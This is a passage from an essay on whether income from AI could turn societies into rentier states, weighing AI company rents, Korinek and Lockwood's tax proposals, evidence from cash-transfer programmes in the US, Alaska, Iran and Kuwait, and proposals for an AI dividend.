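Korinek and Lockwood would replace the lost revenue mainly with taxes on consumption. They also recommend taxing rents and suggest that the public could own part of the AI industry, for example through a sovereign wealth fund. If AI systems eventually controlled most capital and reinvested most of what they produced, consumption taxes would miss that output, and the state would have to tax the capital directly. In their simplest model, the best rate for this capital tax equals the rate at which people discount the future, which Korinek and Lockwood put at about 4%.

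Beblawi thought that taxpayers demand a say in government. It's unclear whether this would hold for someone who receives $30,000 from the state and pays $6,000 of it back in consumption taxes, since that person pays the tax out of money the government provided.

**Predominance.** AI supplies far less than half of any large country's income. Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a fraction of one percent of American GDP even if every dollar counted as rent.

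Most income from AI probably isn't rent. Korinek and Lockwood distinguish rent from the normal return on capital, which is the return investors need to justify the risk. A company that earns just enough to repay the people who financed its data centres collects no rent in their sense, or in Beblawi's, since he contrasted rent with the reward for bearing risk. A company can earn rent from AI only if it has something competitors can't copy.

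Falling prices suggest that competitors copy AI advances quickly. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates ranging from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold, depending on the task and the level of performance. In its *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, Epoch AI also found that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. An oil field can pay its owner for decades, but an AI company that stops improving its models has perhaps a year before people can run something comparable at home. Because it has to keep innovating and taking risks, it looks more like Schumpeter's entrepreneur than a rentier.

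Falling prices alone don't rule out rent, because costs may fall just as fast. Profits are more informative, and so far they are modest. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. Price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue growth by about $600 million. OpenAI made an operating loss of $12.3 billion on revenue of $6.7 billion in the second quarter, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*. Both companies are in a price war with Chinese competitors, as Semafor's *OpenAI sales growth slows, unnerving investors ahead of planned IPO* (2026) describes.

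These losses are weak evidence about the long run. Anthropic's loss includes $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations, and the company blames the loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Excluding stock-based pay and the donation charges, its operating margin was 15%, down from 19%. Companies growing this fast also spend heavily on future products, so their current low profits don't rule out large rents later. Korinek and Lockwood think a concentrated AI industry could earn substantial rents.

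Rent may also go to someone other than the AI companies. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, more than half its revenue. If competition keeps AI cheap, most of the gain goes to users as lower prices, and any remaining rent goes to the owners of inputs that AI needs and that are hard to make more of. Korinek and Lockwood's candidates include land, radio spectrum and deposits of rare earths. A government that owned or taxed these inputs could become a rentier state in something like Beblawi's sense, even without an AI company of its own.

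## Whether payments funded by AI would have the same effects

A society living on AI income could pay people through government jobs, as the Gulf states do, or send them cash, which would affect the reward for work quite differently.

### Three ways to break the link

Here is an illustrative example with invented monthly figures. A citizen is deciding whether to take a private job that pays 1,000.

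Suppose the state offers the same citizen 1,500 for turning up at a ministry. Nobody can hold both jobs, so a citizen who takes the private job earns 500 less.

Now suppose the state closes the ministry and pays every citizen 1,000 in cash, which they keep whether or not they work. Taking the private job then adds the full 1,000 to a citizen's income. The citizen may still turn it down or ask for shorter hours, because people who already have 1,000 need the next 1,000 less. Economists call this an income effect.

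Finally, suppose AI becomes able to do the private job and the wage falls to 100. Work then adds almost nothing to the citizen's income because of the lower wage, not the grant. Without the grant, the job would still pay 100, and the citizen would also be poor.

| Situation | Income without the private job | Income with it | Gain from taking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| State job at 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,000 | −500 |
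| Cash grant of 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Cash grant of 1,000, AI lowers the wage | 1,000 | 1,100 | 100 |

Beblawi's evidence is mostly about state jobs. His remedy would presumably be to stop paying people for attendance, which would work in the top row of the table. In the bottom row, abolishing the grant would leave people with 100 a month and no better job to go to.

The effects also depend on the rules of the grant. If the government withdrew it from anyone who found work, the private job paying 1,000 would add nothing to the citizen's income.

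### Cash in place of state jobs

*Making wealth sharing more efficient in high-rent countries* (Hertog, 2017) proposed unconditional cash grants for citizens of the Gulf states, combined with cuts to energy subsidies and public employment. According to Hertog's figures in a Jordan Times commentary, *The case for an Arabian universal basic income* (2020), the money Kuwait spends on energy subsidies could pay $700 a month to every adult citizen outside the public sector and $230 for every child. Public employees would get only about $200, to cover their higher energy bills, because their salaries already include a large hidden transfer.

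The $500 grant alone would not make private work attractive. Hertog put the gap between public and private pay at about $1,400 a month, so a Kuwaiti who left a government job would still lose about $900 a month after receiving the grant. Hertog would also stop public-sector hiring and gradually shrink the public workforce. By Hertog's estimate, a 10% cut in the public payroll could finance another $650 a month for adults. If all of that went to people outside the public sector, the loss from leaving would fall to about $250 a month.

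Hertog argues that the grant would not discourage work compared with the status quo, because idle public employment does much more damage. This is convincing for Kuwait, but it doesn't apply to countries where few people have such jobs. There, a grant would have the income effect without replacing idle public employment.

The proposal also separates two of Beblawi's claims. Kuwaitis would still receive money for being Kuwaiti, while foreign households would pay more for energy and get no grant. The grant would be income from position by Beblawi's definition, and if such income changes people's values, the grant should too. But citizens would have a much better reason to learn a useful skill and take a private job.

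### What people did when they got cash

*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports the cleanest test of the income effect, a study of 3,000 low-income adults aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois. From November 2020 to October 2023, 1,000 of them, chosen at random, received $1,000 a month from non-profit organisations, and the other 2,000 received $50 a month. The money came with no conditions, and the larger payment raised the average recipient's household income by about 40%.

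Recipients did work less. Compared with the control group:

- Their participation in the labour market was 4.1 percentage points lower.
- They worked one to two hours less a week.
- Their yearly income, leaving out the transfers, was about $1,800 lower.

That is about 16 cents of lost income for every dollar received, or 28 cents when other household members are included. In the example above, a grant of 1,000 would reduce the citizen's own earnings by roughly 160. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* on employment reports that 72% of recipients were in work at the end of the programme, compared with 74% of the control group.

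Recipients spent the extra time mainly on leisure. Vivalt and colleagues found no improvement in the quality of recipients' jobs. Wellbeing rose in the first year but then returned to the control group's level. Recipients became more interested in entrepreneurship and more willing to take financial risks, though they were not significantly more likely to start a business. Beblawi's rentier avoids both work and risk, so the recipients showed at most half of the rentier mentality.

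The recipients' attitudes to work are even harder to reconcile with Beblawi. *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior*, which covers the same experiment, reports some evidence that they came to see work as more important for individuals and for society. A lottery prize is an even purer case of reward by chance. In *Pocketbook Politics*, Brännlund, Cesarini and colleagues (2024) found no evidence that winning changes people's moral values or strengthens their belief that hard work brings success. The second result tests Beblawi's claim less directly, because he would predict a weaker belief.

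Alaska has paid a dividend from its oil fund to nearly every resident, including children, since 1982. The dividend has usually been over $1,000 per person a year since 1996, and the average family gets about $3,900. Because nearly everyone receives it, the state has no natural control group. Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, therefore compared Alaska with an average of other states, weighted to resemble Alaska before the payments began. They found no effect on employment, but the share of Alaskans working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points, or 17%. In a 2017 survey, 55% of Alaskans said the dividend had no effect on work incentives or willingness to work, 21% reported a positive effect and 16% a negative one.

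Jones and Marinescu think two effects roughly cancelled out. Earlier research suggests that the income effect alone should have cut employment by about 1.7 percentage points, while dividend spending in local shops and restaurants should have raised it by about 1.0. This explanation is only suggestive, but if it's right, Alaska is a poor guide to AI abundance. The extra spending created jobs because businesses needed people to serve customers. If machines served them instead, the income effect would remain, but the offsetting job growth would mostly disappear.

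Iran's payments were much larger relative to incomes. When the government raised bread and energy prices in December 2010, it compensated people with monthly cash. Salehi-Isfahani and Mostafavi-Dehzooei (2018), in *Cash transfers and labor supply*, report that the payments reached more than 70 million people and came to 28% of median household income per head. They compared households that got the money at once with those that registered late, and households for which it was a large share of spending with those for which it was a small share. Neither comparison showed a fall in hours or participation, and women and self-employed men worked more. An earlier version, *Cash Transfers and Labor Supply* (2017), found no fall except among young people, who had weak ties to the labour market.

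The comparison with late registrants is not very informative, because they waited only three months, and a family that expects money in March has little reason to behave differently in January from one already receiving it. IGC's *Do cash transfers make the poor work less?* replies that poor families could hardly borrow against the coming payments. The other comparison is better because the transfers ranged from 3.2% of income for the richest fifth of households to 44.3% for the poorest. Still, part of the money only covered higher prices, and Mostafavi Dehzooei (2016), in *Essays in Labor and Development Economics*, looks only at the first two years, before inflation reduced the transfers' value.

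None of this shows what large, permanent payments would do to a whole society with little paid work left. The American recipients got a lot of money, but they knew it would stop after three years, and most people around them got nothing. The effect on their income grew during the study, so a permanent grant might well have a larger effect. Alaska's dividend is permanent and nearly universal but small. Iran's payments were universal but large only at first. In all three places, people who wanted more money could still try to earn it.

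### Why size matters

A simple model shows why it's risky to extrapolate from these programmes to much larger payments. In Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, a person gets utility u from consumption above a subsistence level c₀, and utility v from leisure. Let T be the person's unearned income and w the most they could earn by working all the time. If T covers subsistence, they work only if w is greater than

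v′(1) / u′(T − c₀).

The numerator is the value of the first bit of leisure a person would give up, and the denominator is the value of a little more money to someone who already has T. A bigger grant makes extra money less valuable, which raises the wage needed to get anyone to work.

For illustration, suppose subsistence costs 400, u is logarithmic and v′(1) is 0.5. The threshold is then half the amount by which the grant exceeds 400. With a grant of 1,000, the threshold is 300, so a job paying 1,000 is worth doing for at least some hours, but a job paying 100 isn't. With a grant of 3,000, the threshold rises to 1,300, and even the job paying 1,000 isn't worth taking. A sufficiently generous AI dividend could therefore end most paid work even if wages never fell, though these numbers are invented and can't be used to estimate how generous it would have to be.

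### When machines do the producing

Beblawi saw a capable graduate sitting idle in a ministry as a loss to the economy. If a machine can do the graduate's work for less than it costs to feed a person, that loss largely disappears. Korinek and Juelfs go further and argue that making people work in such an economy would waste their time. In their model, the policy that maximises total welfare phases out work, starting with the people who produce least and enjoy their jobs least.

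People also get structure, purpose, identity and company from their jobs. Korinek and Juelfs call these benefits work amenities and add them to their model. People who value them enough would keep working even at a wage of zero, and an unconditional basic income would allow that. Korinek and Juelfs suspect that most people don't value them that much, citing a Gallup finding that nearly 85% of employees worldwide are not engaged at work. But this is weak evidence, because people can be bored by a job and still miss its routine and colleagues when it ends.

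Their better evidence comes from comparing people who lose their jobs with people who retire. Losing a job tends to harm people's mental and physical health, their families and their children's schooling, whereas retirement on average makes people happier. Korinek and Juelfs attribute the difference to social context, since retirees have their own customs and institutions and a shared belief that they have earned their rest. They conclude that society could learn to provide purpose and company without jobs, perhaps by coming to see the end of work as humanity's retirement.

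However, a 20-year-old who has never worked has not earned a rest and may not find that story persuasive. Korinek and Juelfs accept that the change could take a generation, and that governments might support jobs in the meantime for those who want them. Social standing may be the easier problem, because much of the shame of unemployment comes from living among people who work. Skills are a harder problem, because people learn many of them to earn money from employers and would need another reason to learn without that reward.

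Noreena Hertz (2026) of the UCL Policy Lab argues in a commentary that income without agency is not enough. Hertz fears a society of "passive spectators" who no longer feel needed, and would spend part of the wealth from AI on care, education, the arts and local democracy. Korinek and Juelfs could agree with most of that, since caring for someone needn't be a paid job. Their main disagreement with Hertz is about power. Hertz expects a few owners to keep the chips and models and pay everyone else an allowance too small to let them challenge the owners. Korinek and Juelfs derive their ideal allocation from a planner who wants everyone to do well, so people would not need leverage over the planner.

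### Whether recipients defend their payments

Beblawi expected people who live on the state's money to demand little from the state. In the Texas and Illinois experiment, the cash had no effect on political participation. But OpenResearch's *Key Findings* on politics points out that the money didn't come from the government, so the experiment can't show what dependence on a ruler does. Recipients did feel warmer towards their state's governor, who had nothing to do with the payments, which gives Beblawi's view some support. A governor who did pay them might gain more goodwill.

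Alaskans have taken an active interest in their oil money. After legislators quickly spent a windfall of nearly $900 million, voters set up the fund in the 1970s, partly to limit what officials could spend. In the 2017 survey, 40% said the dividend had made quite a bit or a great deal of difference to their lives. Iranians received similar payments. When President Hassan Rouhani proposed ending them in the 2018 budget, parliament overturned the decision, and according to the Iran study, the plan may have helped to spark that winter's protests.

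People can defend a payment without demanding a say in government, and the Gulf citizens Beblawi described also guarded their privileges. Alaskans could also vote on the fund. People who live entirely on AI income would have more reason than Alaskans to defend it, but they couldn't threaten to strike, and if the intelligence curse argument is right, their rulers might not fear a revolt either.

### Proposals for an AI dividend

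Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has proposed an American Equity Fund, which Hertz describes as taxing large companies and private land at 2.5% a year and paying every American adult an annual dividend. Korinek and Juelfs suggest starting with a modest basic income and tying it to the part of national income that doesn't come from labour, so that it would grow automatically as machines took over more work. Both payments resemble the cash grant in the example, and neither would penalise anyone for working.

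Hertz's own proposal, from January 2026, is an International AI Dividend Fund for countries that have no leading AI companies and could lose jobs to automation while the profits go to California or Shenzhen. The fund would collect a modest levy on the profits or computing use of the largest AI and cloud companies and direct the money to the countries that automation hits hardest. Hertz admits that this would be politically difficult.

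If the money went to governments and grew large enough to dominate their economies, the receiving countries would meet all four of Beblawi's conditions for a rentier state. Paying citizens directly would avoid that, but Korinek and Juelfs warn that a worldwide basic income would need special arrangements, such as benefits in kind, to reach people in autocracies.
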